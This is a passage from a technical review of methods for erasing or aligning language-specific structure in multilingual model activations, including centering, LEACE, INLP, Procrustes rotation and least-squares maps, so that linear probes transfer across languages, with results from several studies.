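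An earlier method by Yang and colleagues treats each language separately, deleting the directions along which that language's activations vary most. This requires a language label at test time. The method also can't distinguish variation due to language from variation in meaning, because it never compares languages. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the best number of directions to remove was between 14 and 17 for sentence matching but only one for the question-answering task.

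### Directions from translated texts

Language means can show only a constant shift between languages. Translations of the same item can also show shifts that vary from one item to another. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* starts from the hypothesis that the activations for a text and its translation differ mainly in how the model encodes language. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turn such differences into a subspace with a method they call DIFFPCA:

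1. For each item i, average its activations over all L translations to get h̄ᵢ.
2. Subtract that average from the activation for each language: R = h − h̄ᵢ.
3. Scale each R to length 1, so that a few very long ones don't dominate.
4. Run principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the scaled vectors vary most, and keep the first r.

Averaging the unscaled R over all items in one language gives μ − μ̄, which is what LSAR decomposes. DIFFPCA also uses the differences between items that cancel out in this average. In the translation model that Mathewson studied, these differences were larger than the constant shift.

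DIFFPCA can therefore find more than L − 1 directions. Punglia and colleagues took 7,500 competition maths problems in eleven languages and fitted subspaces on half of them. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, ten LSAR directions captured an average of 43.1% of the squared length of the translation differences in the other half. Ten DIFFPCA directions captured 47.9% and 100 captured 74.0%, while 100 random directions captured 2.8%.

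Capturing a large share of the translation differences does not prove that a direction is about language. Translation changes the words and tokens, and perhaps how the model represents the mathematics. The subspaces also overlap with directions along which activations generally vary a lot. On a second set of maths problems, with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ten LSAR directions captured 24.0% of the translation differences and ten DIFFPCA directions captured 29.6%. Ten directions chosen for their high variance, without language labels, captured 26.5%. Deleting any of these subspaces also removes a lot of ordinary variation.

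DIFFPCA does not guarantee that languages will have equal means. Scaling gives short and long differences equal weight, and the first r components may leave out part of the shift between the means.

### Directions from a language classifier

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove gender information from word vectors, finds its directions by training classifiers. To remove language information:

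1. Train a linear classifier to predict the language. Its weights form a matrix W, with one row per language.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors for which Wx = 0. The classifier then gives every activation the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat.
4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common language.

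One round of projection is rarely enough, because many directions can predict the same property. After 35 rounds to remove gender, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because the method only targets linear classifiers.

INLP needs so many rounds partly because of how it chooses directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain that the classifier Ravfogel and colleagues used, a support vector machine, depends mainly on the examples nearest the boundary, so projecting out the direction it finds can leave the class averages far apart. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead projected out the direction between the averages. For two classes, this single projection made gender as hard to detect linearly as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP did.

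INLP changed other properties of the word vectors more than the single targeted projection did, including how well their similarities matched human judgements. Adding random projections to the targeted one reproduced those changes, which suggests that INLP's extra rounds mostly deleted unrelated information. With L classes, the targeted method takes L − 1 projections. For languages, it aims to remove the same subspace as LSAR with r = L − 1.

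Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, ran 20 rounds of INLP on mBERT activations from TED talk transcripts in 15 languages. If each round deleted one direction per language, INLP would have deleted 300 of mBERT's 768 dimensions, while LSAR would delete at most 14. They then sorted the activations into 15 clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the languages, where 100% is a perfect match. At the last layer, the match was 80.5% before the deletion, 11.4% after it, and 90.4% when they kept only the deleted part.

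Gonen and colleagues also checked whether the activations still held the meaning of words. mBERT predicts words by comparing an activation with a stored vector for each word, and they deleted the language directions from both the activations and the stored vectors. For tokens in English sentences, the share of English words among the ten most likely predictions fell from 78% to 41%. The predictions stayed close in meaning to the original word, with their average cosine similarity to it going from 0.471 to 0.438. The new predictions for "mother" included its Russian and Greek translations.

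### The equal-means theorem

INLP tests whether one kind of classifier fails after the projection. *LEACE* (2023) instead proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all the classes (here, the languages) have the same mean. A constant guess gives every text the same scores, such as each language's share of the data. A loss is convex if the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. The usual training losses, including log loss and squared error, are convex.

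**If every language has the same mean activation μ, no linear classifier of language can have a lower average loss than a constant guess.** A linear classifier gives an activation x the scores Wx + b. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss on one language is at least the loss of its average scores for that language, Wμ + b. These average scores are the same for every language, so they are a constant guess. The classifier therefore does no better than that guess on any language, or overall.

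**If the means differ, some linear classifier does beat a constant guess.** At least one language then has a mean that differs from the mean of all the other texts. Call the difference δ and the language's share of the texts p. Let the task be to predict 1 for this language and 0 for the others, with squared error as the loss. The best constant guess is p, with an average error of p(1 − p). Now guess p + ε δ·(x − μ̄) instead, where ε is a small positive number and μ̄ is the average of all the activations. The average error becomes

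p(1 − p) − 2ε p(1 − p)|δ|² + ε²V

where V is the variance of δ·x. For small enough ε, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the error is lower than before. A similar small adjustment also lowers log loss.

The middle term comes from the covariance between the label and the activation, which equals p(1 − p)δ. So the activations have zero covariance with every language label exactly when all languages have the same mean activation.

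On the data used to compute the means, per-language centering meets the condition because it makes every language's mean exactly zero. LSAR also meets it if r = L − 1. The means may differ again on new text. Punglia and colleagues fitted subspaces on one set of maths problems and projected them out of activations from another set, but retrained classifiers still identified the language of over 99.7% of those activations.

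The theorem does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Suppose that, along one direction, 90% of English activations are at −1 and 10% are at 9, while 90% of Hindi activations are at 1 and 10% are at −9. Both means are zero, but a threshold at zero still identifies the language of 90% of the texts. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that outliers can cause this problem, although their method worked in practice.

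Two languages can also have the same overall mean but different means within a concept class. For example, the mean for harmful prompts could differ between English and Hindi. This happens whenever the concept direction differs between the languages. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly note that after gender is removed from a set of biographies, a classifier might still detect it among the nurses. They therefore train each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class. For a harmfulness probe, each round would separate the languages using only harmful prompts or only harmless ones.

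### Centering as erasure with known labels

Many different edits can make the language means equal. *Oracle LEACE*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the LEACE method, derives the edit that changes the activations least when the language of every text is known. This edit uses a regression to predict the activations from the language labels, subtracts the prediction and adds back the overall mean.

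With one label per language, the regression predicts each text's language mean, so the edit is

x′ = x − μ + μ̄

That is the same as centering each language's activations and then adding the same vector to every text's activations. With two equally common languages, each language's mean activation moves halfway towards the other's.

This is the smallest edit that equalises the means, measured by the average squared distance that texts move. Any such edit has to move each language's mean to a common point. The average squared distance is smallest when all texts in a language move by the same vector, because any variation between them adds to it. The best common point is the overall mean. This holds however one weights the directions in activation space.

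EleutherAI warns, however, that this edit can add information about the label that a nonlinear classifier can use. For example, a prompt made only of digits might have the same activation whether the system treats it as English or Hindi. After centering, its activation depends on which language's mean the system subtracted. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on edited data often detected the removed concept better than networks trained on the original data. A fixed map such as projection removal can't add information in this way, because it maps identical activations to the same output.

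### LEACE

LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalises the means without using labels at test time, among maps that multiply activations by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. Let Σ now be the covariance of all the activations, pooled over languages. The method has three steps:

1. Whiten: compute Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ̄). This rescales activation space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, with no correlations.
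2. Project: delete the directions along which the whitened language means differ, of which there are at most L − 1.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add back μ̄.

If the columns of Q are the directions deleted in step 2, the whole map is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Qᵀ Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ̄)

The whitened μ − μ̄ lies in the span of those directions, so step 2 reduces it to zero. Every language mean then equals μ̄, so the equal-means theorem applies.

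Ignoring any shift common to all texts, centering, LEACE and ordinary projection with two languages all move an activation along δ, the difference between the language means. They differ in how far they move it. Centering determines the distance from the known language label. LEACE estimates the label with a linear formula, proportional to δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ̄), that gives more weight to directions where the languages differ most relative to other variation. Ordinary projection uses the activation's position along δ, which also depends on everything else that varies in that direction. If a linear regression could predict the language perfectly, LEACE would give the same result as centering.

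Suppose activations have three entries and two equally common languages have means (−1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1). Within each language, the entries differ from the mean by independent amounts e, f and g, with standard deviations of 1, 0.1 and 1. The second entry therefore nearly determines the language. A frozen probe uses only the first entry, where e encodes the concept.

| Method | Frozen probe's score after the edit | Average squared distance moved |
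|---|---|---|
| Centering with known labels | e | 3.00 |
| LEACE | 0.99e − 0.98f − 0.01g | 3.03 |
| Ordinary projection | 0.67e − 0.33f − 0.33g | 3.67 |

LEACE barely affects the probe because f is small. Ordinary projection weakens the concept and mixes in g, which is unrelated to the concept.

This advantage largely disappears if the linear probe is retrained. LEACE and LSAR with r = L − 1 both delete exactly the differences between language means, so a linear map plus a constant can convert either method's output into the other's. In the example, the first entry minus the second is e − f after either edit, and a retrained probe can use that difference. The choice between them matters for frozen probes, probes with a penalty on large weights, cosine comparisons, and edits inside a model whose later layers use the activations.

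LEACE also needs more data than estimating the language means does. For activations with 3,584 entries, Σ contains about 6.4 million distinct numbers, and errors in small variances become large when the method divides by them. Punglia and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing their estimate of Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix. They also tried a LEACE-style edit on the DIFFPCA directions, but the theorem doesn't cover that edit, because the differences between the means may not lie in the span of those directions.

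All methods need text in known languages to compute the correction, but only centering needs the language of each new text. L is the number of languages.

| Method | Language label at test time | Parallel data | Directions removed | Guarantee on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-language centering | Yes | No | None | Equal means |
| LSAR | No | No | r, at most L − 1 | Equal means if r = L − 1 |
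| DIFFPCA | No | Yes | r, which can exceed L − 1 | None |
| INLP | No | No | Up to L per round | Each trained classifier becomes useless, but a new one may succeed |
| LEACE | No | No | At most L − 1 | Equal means with the smallest average change |

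## Aligning languages by scaling, rotation or a learned linear map

After mean subtraction, two languages' activations can still differ in spread and orientation. Activations in one language may vary more along some directions than those in the other. They may also be rotated relative to each other, so that the direction that encodes the concept in English encodes something else in Urdu. Xiao and colleagues suspected both differences because mean shifting brought their transferred probes closer to in-language accuracy without reaching it.

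Four corrections do more than shift the activations. They all start by centering each language's activations and require knowing the language of each new text. The last column gives the number of values to estimate when activations have 3,584 entries, as in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Correction | Data needed | What it repairs besides the mean | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the standard deviation | Unlabelled text in each language | Different spread along single coordinates | 3,584 per language |
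| Covariance matching | Much more unlabelled text | Different spread along any direction | 6.4 million per language |
| Rotation | Translation pairs | Different orientation | 6.4 million per language pair |
| Unrestricted linear map | Translation pairs | Different spread and orientation | 12.8 million per language pair |

### How similar languages are once centred

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) collected about 262,000 token activations from XLM-R in each of 88 languages and found the directions along which each language varies most. A median of 335 directions, out of 768, covered most of a language's variance. Keeping only a language's own directions barely hurt XLM-R's predictions of masked words, but using another language's directions and mean hurt them badly. Using the other language's directions with the text's own mean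 did only moderate damage in the middle layers, so much of the difference between languages in those layers is a difference in means.

They also compared the shapes of the clouds directly. A covariance matrix describes a cloud as an ellipsoid, with a spread along each of its axes. For languages A and B with covariance matrices K_A and K_B, the distance is

distance = √(Σᵢ log² λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. Each is a ratio of the two languages' variances along one direction, so identical ellipsoids have a distance of zero. To make the numbers easier to interpret, Chang and colleagues calculated how far they would have to rotate or stretch a cloud to put it equally far from its original shape. In layers 6 to 11 of 12, the average distance matched a rotation of less than 5 degrees, or a stretch of less than 1.6 times along each axis. Spanish and Chinese at layer 8 differed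 by the equivalent of 2 degrees or 1.53 times.

The angle and the stretch both describe the same distance, so they don't show whether the languages differ by a rotation or a stretch. A small angle can also matter. If a cloud is 100 times wider along one axis than another, rotating it by 2 degrees makes it 3.6 times wider along the narrow one. Chang and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the similarity between languages because 52 of the 88 they sampled were Indo-European and only two were African. They add that two languages could have the same distribution along an axis but use it for different features. A probe depends on those features, and covariance can't identify them.

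### Matching the spread

The simplest correction for spread divides each centred coordinate i by its standard deviation in that language:

x′ᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

To use an existing probe, one multiplies the standardized target activations by the source language's standard deviation and adds the source mean. This has the same effect as multiplying each probe weight wᵢ by σₛ,ᵢ/σₜ,ᵢ, the ratio of the source and target standard deviations. Unlike a shift, this rescaling can change how the probe ranks examples, but if the ratio is the same for every coordinate, the ranking and AUROC stay the same and only the spread of the scores changes.

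That can still matter for false alarms. In the earlier example, the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. If the target cloud is twice as wide in every respect, including the distance between the classes, the rate after centering is 9%, and dividing by the standard deviation brings it back to 5%. If only the spread within each class doubles, dividing lowers the rate from 21% to just 16%. The standard deviation combines the spread within classes with the distance between them, so dividing by it can't correct either one separately. For the same reason, a target sample with unusually few harmful prompts would give the wrong scale for a harmfulness probe.

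*Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Zhao, Eger and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this correction on the last layers of mBERT and XLM-R, using batch normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation over a small batch, here of eight texts. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, with training in English and testing in other languages. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 points for mBERT and 2.5 for XLM-R. Fine-tuning the encoders to bring translated words closer together, which requires parallel text, raised mBERT's accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered XLM-R's by 0.2.

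Batch normalisation subtracts the means as well as dividing by the standard deviations, so it is unclear how much the division contributed. Larger batches helped less than smaller ones, although they should estimate a language's mean and standard deviation more accurately. On a second task, scoring translations by the similarity of their word vectors, XLM-R gained 27.1 points. But uncorrected XLM-R gave almost any two words a cosine similarity near 1, so subtracting the means may explain much of that gain.

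Dividing by standard deviations misses differences in spread along diagonal directions, which involve several coordinates at once. **Covariance matching** handles these by giving the target cloud the source cloud's whole ellipsoid:

x′ = μₛ + Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ^(−1/2) (x − μₜ)

Here Σₛ and Σₜ are the covariance matrices of the source and target languages. The formula first whitens the target language's activations, as LEACE does, and then multiplies by Σₛ^(1/2) to give them the source language's covariance. Like LEACE, this method needs a lot of text.

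Once the target cloud is equally wide in every direction, rotating it doesn't change its covariance, and every rotation leads to the same final ellipsoid. Covariance therefore can't determine which rotation to use, even when it is estimated from more text. The formula above uses no rotation at that step.

A toy example from Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, shows how badly covariance matching can fail. In English, two true claims have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two false ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe that reads the first coordinate separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so truth lies along the second coordinate. Centering moves the true claims to (−1, 2) and (1, 2). Covariance matching then doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, which puts the four Arabic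 points on the four English ones. But the true Arabic claims are at (−2, 1) and (2, 1), so the probe still gets half of the claims wrong. Rotating the centered points clockwise by 90 degrees instead puts every claim at the same point as its translation.

### Rotation

Finding that rotation takes translation pairs, because the pairs determine which Arabic point belongs with which English one. Let the n rows of a matrix A be the centred target-language activations, and let the rows of B be the centred source-language activations of the same texts. The best rotation R makes AR as close as possible to B, measured by the total squared distance, with the condition that RᵀR = I. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution:

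AᵀB = USVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The first equation is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. The condition RᵀR = I means that R preserves every length and angle, though it also allows reflections. A rotation therefore loses no information, but it also can't correct a difference in spread. For a linear probe, rotating the activations is equivalent to rotating w. In the earlier example where the concept direction differed by 60 degrees, the right rotation would undo the loss that centering could not.

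Centering has to come before rotation because a rotation turns the activations around the origin. Kulshreshtha, Redondo-García and Chang (2020) measured the effect of centering first in *Cross-lingual Alignment Methods for Multilingual BERT*. They rotated English mBERT activations into another language's space, trained a model to label words from the rotated activations, and tested it in that language. The table gives F1, a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 100, for rotations fitted on 30,000 translated sentences per language.

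| Target language | No correction | Rotation only | Centering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 76.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Armenian | 62.4 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| Hindi | 50.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| Turkish | 21.2 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
| Thai | 9.6 | 9.1 | 11.9 |

Turkish scores rose by 17 points, nearly all from the rotation. Thai scores improved only with centering and remained very low, which suggests that Thai representations differ from English ones in more than position and orientation. However, the tasks varied between languages, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues tuned their settings on the same data they used to report results.

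A bilingual dictionary can replace the translated sentences, which is useful for languages with little parallel text. Each word's vector is then an average over its occurrences, which mixes the different senses of a word like "bank". Translated sentences usually worked better, but the dictionary worked better for Hindi, with an F1 of 57.9.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, asked which languages need their own rotation. Their probes use mBERT's word activations to predict sentence structure, such as the number of grammatical links between two words. Each probe rotates the activations, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The researchers trained three versions on nine languages: a separate probe for each language, one probe shared by all, and a probe with shared weights but a separate rotation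 for each language.

For grammatical distance, sharing the whole probe across languages lowered the rank correlation with the true distances by an average of 0.005 in the Indo-European languages and 0.022 in the others. The drop was 0.039 in Chinese, 0.032 in Basque and 0.027 in Arabic, but zero in English and Finnish. Giving each language its own rotation removed almost all of the loss. Separate rotations made a larger difference for a probe that predicts how specific a word's meaning is, measured by its depth in a hierarchy from general to specific terms. In Arabic, sharing that probe lowered the correlation by 0.305, compared with 0.024 with separate rotations. Languages whose grammar and vocabulary were more similar to English generally lost less from sharing.

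These rotations were learned from labelled examples in every language, so they are weaker evidence that the clouds are rotated copies of one another. A rotation can turn any direction into any other, so fitting one with labels gives a probe nearly as much freedom as retraining it, and needs nearly as much data. With no labelled Chinese sentences, the shared probe found the correct grammatical parent of 52.9% of Chinese words, compared with 34.4% for the version with separate rotations. With 100 sentences, the separate rotations were still behind, at 50.3% against 53.7%. They led only with 1,000 sentences, at 60.6% against 57.2%.

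### An unrestricted linear map

Dropping the condition RᵀR = I leaves the ordinary least-squares problem of finding the d × d matrix W that makes AW as close as possible to B. W can rotate, stretch, shrink and delete directions in any combination.

A few hundred pairs don't determine such a map. Each column of W predicts one source coordinate from all the target coordinates. With 3,584 dimensions and 500 pairs, that means 500 equations for 3,584 unknowns, so infinitely many maps fit the pairs exactly. The usual choice is

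W = A⁺B

where A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of A. To compute it, one takes the singular value decomposition of A, inverts the singular values that aren't zero, and leaves the rest at zero. Among all the maps that fit equally well, this gives the one with the smallest entries, measured by their sum of squares.

The smallest map also sends any direction perpendicular to all the target activations in A to zero, because the pairs don't constrain the map in that direction and zero is the smallest choice. In the toy example, suppose activations have a third coordinate that is zero for all four claims. The least-squares map deletes a new claim's third coordinate, while a rotation keeps it. As with projection removal, the deletion can help or hurt the probe.

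A rotation fitted on too few pairs is also underdetermined, but it can't remove any part of an activation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted rotations on 750 translated claims in two models and compared two rotations that fit equally well. The AUROC of the models' true-or-false verdicts differed by less than 0.001 between the two rotations. At most 1.7% of the squared length of a new activation lay outside the directions covered by the 750 claims. That share might be larger on more varied text, since nearly three quarters of the claims were about twin cities, shared borders or official languages.

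For a linear probe, the least-squares map has a simpler interpretation. The probe's score on a mapped activation is x·(Ww), and

Ww = A⁺(Bw)

Bw lists the English probe's scores on the English texts. Multiplying Bw by A⁺ fits a regression that predicts those scores from the translations' activations. Applying an English probe after the map is therefore the same as training an Urdu probe with the English probe's scores as labels. Xiao and colleagues fitted their map on translated training questions, for which the English scores largely reflect the true labels. This makes it less surprising that the map nearly matched in-language probes. Fitting the map on translation pairs from unrelated text would be a harder test.

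Xiao and colleagues also found signs of filtering. It took 116 directions to cover 95% of the variance in a set of English questions, but only 87 after the English was mapped onto Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer did better on the mapped English activations than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise, but English activations may encode the concept more clearly, in which case a Khmer probe could do better on them without any filtering.

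A more flexible map can also fit the quirks of individual sentences. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) aligned models that were each trained separately on one language. More flexible maps brought translations closer together on average than a rotation did, but made it harder to pick out the right translation from other sentences.

### Maps inside a running model

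INCLINE, a method from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, applies the least-squares idea while a model runs. They fit a map to English at every layer from 500 sentence pairs, using last-token activations. When a prompt arrives in the other language, they change its last-token activation h to

h′ = h + αWh

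and let the model continue. The strength α lies between −1 and 1, and they choose it for each language and task on validation data. On XStoryCloze, where a model picks the right ending for a story, this raised the average accuracy of BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, a multilingual model, from 75.0% to 79.9%. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.2%.

A constant vector achieved about two thirds of both gains. Wang and colleagues compared INCLINE with a method that adds the average difference between English and non-English activations, much like mean shifting, and it reached 78.2% and 64.0%. (The methods also differ in which layers and tokens they change, so this is not a clean test of the map.)

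The formula doesn't fully fit the idea of alignment, because it adds the predicted English activation to the original instead of replacing it. For Chinese, the best α on XStoryCloze was negative, so the model did best when Wang and colleagues subtracted the predicted English activation. They suggest that the sign depends on how closely a language is related to English. Part of the gain may also come from tuning α, whatever the direction of the change.

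Ahmad and colleagues compared a rotation with an unrestricted linear map by applying each to activations while the models ran. They corrected the last-token activation at up to three layers, which they chose using labelled claims, and measured how well the model's own preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" separated true claims from false ones. Averaged over eight models and seven languages, AUROC was 0.820 without correction, 0.853 with a shift and rotation, and 0.786 with a shift and least-squares map. Fitting the rotation on mismatched translation pairs lowered AUROC to 0.621, so the gain depends on pairing the translations correctly.

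The least-squares map did worse than no correction here, although a similar map worked well for Xiao and colleagues' probes. This may be because a probe depends on the map being accurate along only one direction, while the model's later layers use many directions, and an error along any of them can affect the answer.

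## How much probe accuracy comes back, and for which languages

Subtracting language means restores a lot of accuracy at layers where transfer fails badly, but very little where it already works. In the most detailed test on a large language model, which covered only English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting added 22 percentage points at an early layer and half a point at a late one. For low-resource languages such as Khmer, Amharic and Twi, the available figures are mostly averages over many languages, or come from studies that don't compare probes with and without the correction.

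### Mixed results with multilingual BERT

Liu and colleagues used mBERT's layer 8 to match sentences with their translations in the Tatoeba collection. Mean shifting helped in eight of eleven languages. For example, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 29.1% in Arabic and from 13.7% to 17.5% in Thai. But it fell from 61.0% to 51.5% in Vietnamese, and the average gain over all eleven languages was 0.4 points. Centering did not raise accuracy in any of the eleven.

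They also fine-tuned mBERT on English grammar tasks and tested it in 13 other languages. Both corrections improved part-of-speech tagging in most languages, although neither helped in Vietnamese and mean shifting didn't help in Thai. Only centering improved parsing, which requires working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. Distance from English doesn't explain the losses either, since Arabic, Thai and Turkish gained on sentence matching while Russian and Hindi lost. None of these tasks uses a linear probe on frozen activations, so the results are weak evidence of how centering affects such a probe.

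### False-premise questions in eight languages

Xiao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect questions that rest on a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" For every question, annotators wrote a counterpart with the opposite premise (here, "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"). GPT-4o then translated the questions from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. False premises are therefore equally common in every language, as mean shifting requires.

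Exact figures for mean shifting are available only for the test on English, Thai and Chinese. The table shows average accuracy when a probe trained on one of these languages is applied to another. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracies.

| Layer | Plain transfer | Mean shifting, translated text | Mean shifting, untranslated text | Share of the gap recovered (translated text) | Displacement along w |
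|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% | 63% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% | 56% | 1.2 |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 34% | 0.3 |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 15% | 0.2 |

Xiao and colleagues give no in-language accuracy for this test, so the shares of the gap recovered are estimates based on 89%, the English probe's accuracy on English questions at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. In-language accuracy is probably lower than that at layers 4 and 5, which would make the true shares higher. If it were 80% at layer 4, mean shifting would have recovered 84% of the gap. The estimate for layer 18 is very unreliable, because using 87% instead of 89% would raise it from 15% to 46%. It is safer to conclude that there was little left to recover at that layer.

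The displacement column explains why the gains differ so much. Mean shifting only moves a linear probe's threshold, so at each layer the probe ranked the questions equally well before and after the correction. If the scores follow bell curves, an accuracy of 75.6% at the best threshold corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84. At layer 4, then, the probe ranked foreign questions fairly well while its accuracy was close to guessing. To produce that, the target language's scores must have moved by about 2.2 times the spread within each class. At layer 18, a move of 0.2 is enough to explain the loss. (These are rough figures, because they treat an average over several language pairs as if it were one pair.)

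Choosing a good layer improved transfer more than correcting a bad one. Uncorrected transfer at layer 18 was 10 points better than transfer with mean shifting at layer 4. In Xie and colleagues' test on product reviews, however, the last layer beat the middle one after projection removal.

Subtracting means from untranslated text gave 84% of the gain from translated text at layer 4 and 92% at layer 5. The untranslated questions came from a different dataset, about real and invented people, places and events, and covered different subjects in each language. So the means don't need to come from the probe's own task, at least when the displacement is large. At layers 17 and 18, the results from translated and untranslated text differ by about half a point or less.

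### What the averages leave out

Xiao and colleagues also applied mean shifting to all eight languages. On average, it substantially improved transfer across the layers, but transfer accuracy stayed below in-language accuracy. Training on one language and testing on another gives 56 pairs. Khmer or Lao is the target in 14 of them, and only two of those have English as the source. The average would be almost the same even if mean shifting had done nothing for those two pairs.

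Last-token probes lost an average of 2.8 points of accuracy when applied to another language, but English probes lost 10 points on Khmer (89% to 79%). Xiao and colleagues found that probes from every other language did worse on Khmer than on any other target language.

Part of that 10-point drop may not be a transfer loss, because the 89% is the English probe's accuracy on English. Xiao and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same language are more accurate for high-resource languages, so a Khmer probe would probably score below 89% on Khmer, which would put the transfer loss below 10 points. Mean shifting's result for English to Khmer appears only within the eight-language average, so the share it recovered for this pair can't be calculated.

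The least-squares map nearly closed the average gap. In Qwen2.5-14B, its best accuracy for Khmer was 88.2%, reached by mapping Khmer activations into the Malay activation space and applying a Malay probe at layer 29. Its best accuracy for Lao was 86.6%, with a Thai probe at layer 32. Both accuracies are higher than those of the languages' own probes, so the map would have recovered more than 100% of the gap for these two languages.

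These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Each is the best result from 336 combinations of seven source languages and 48 layers. With 1,200 test questions, chance alone moves an accuracy of 88% by about a point either way, and picking the highest of several hundred results tends to select those that chance has raised. The map also learned from translations of the probe's own training questions, which is close to having labels. Neither figure can be compared with the 79% for English to Khmer, which comes from a smaller model and a different source language. The results show that Khmer activations contain the concept, but not that subtracting a mean would be enough to read it.

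Fine-tuning can also improve transfer. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Khmer–English question pairs without answers, which raised average probe accuracy at the best layer by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points. As with mean shifting, the largest gains came where transfer had been poor. But fine-tuning changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who needs to monitor a model as it is.

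### Held-out languages in speech encoders

The widest test of centering uses speech recordings in 76 languages. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier trained probes to match a spoken sentence with its English text. In their main test, they train the probe on every language but one and test it on the one left out. One set of recordings, FLEURS, covers 40 languages and has several speakers reading sentences from Wikipedia. Random guessing among the 350 FLEURS test sentences would be right 0.3% of the time.

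The table gives accuracy on FLEURS sentences that contain a name, averaged over languages other than English. The multilingual probe is one probe trained on all the languages, including the one tested. The last column shows how centering affected the held-out probe on the full set of sentences.

| Speech encoder | In-language probe | Held-out probe | Multilingual probe | Effect of centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
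| w2v-BERT-2.0 | 42% | 40% | 55% | Closes the gap to in-language |
| MMS-1B | 33% | 21% | 39% | Closes the gap to in-language |
| XEUS | 41% | 21% | 36% | Little |
| mHuBERT-147 | 23% | 12% | 20% | Little |
| OmniASR-W2V-7B | 36% | 41% | 44% | Little |
| OmniASR-LLM-7B | 87% | 67% | 88% | Closes part of the gap |

Probes on MMS-1B and XEUS both lose a lot of accuracy on languages they weren't trained on, but centering recovers it only for MMS-1B. A constant shift between languages therefore can't be the main problem in XEUS. Its activations encode plenty of meaning within each language, but the held-out probe still can't decode it, as one would expect if the meaning lies along different directions in different languages. Probes on OmniASR-W2V-7B lose no accuracy on held-out languages.

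Training an encoder to transcribe speech made centering more useful. The last row of the table shows OmniASR-7B after this training. Over all sentences, transcription training raised in-language accuracy from 30% to 82%, but the held-out probe reached only 57%, a gap of 25 points. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier say in one place that centering recovers most of the lost transfer and in another that it partially closes the gap. Either way, transcription training seems to have added a large constant shift between languages as well as more information about meaning.

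The in-language probe is trained on about 2,600 recordings and the held-out probe on about 100,000 in other languages, so in-language accuracy isn't a true ceiling in this study. With OmniASR-W2V-7B, the held-out probe was more accurate than the in-language one in 24 of 39 languages. The multilingual probe is a fairer ceiling for most encoders, and matching the in-language probe would close only part of the gap to it. If centering raised MMS-1B's held-out accuracy from 21% to the in-language 33%, it would recover 12 of the 18 points between the held-out and multilingual probes, or 67%. For w2v-BERT-2.0, matching the in-language probe would recover only 2 of 15 points, or 13%.

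The choice of languages matters just as much. To check that their results were stable, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier retrained some probes several times on English, German, Hindi, Mandarin, Swahili and Yoruba. For w2v-BERT-2.0, average accuracy on these six was 44.9% in-language and 21.9% held-out, a gap of 23 points compared with 2 in the table. English accounts for some of the difference, because the English probe can match spoken words directly to written ones. It can't account for all of it, since even a 100-point gap in English would leave an average gap of about 8 points in the other five languages.

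### Recordings with a single speaker

The other recordings are of the New Testament, in 48 languages with one speaker each. They cover most of the study's low-resource languages. For verses that contain a name, MMS-1B's in-language probes were 61% accurate and its held-out probes 11%. For XEUS, the figures were 63% and 10%. Centering closed only a small part of these gaps.

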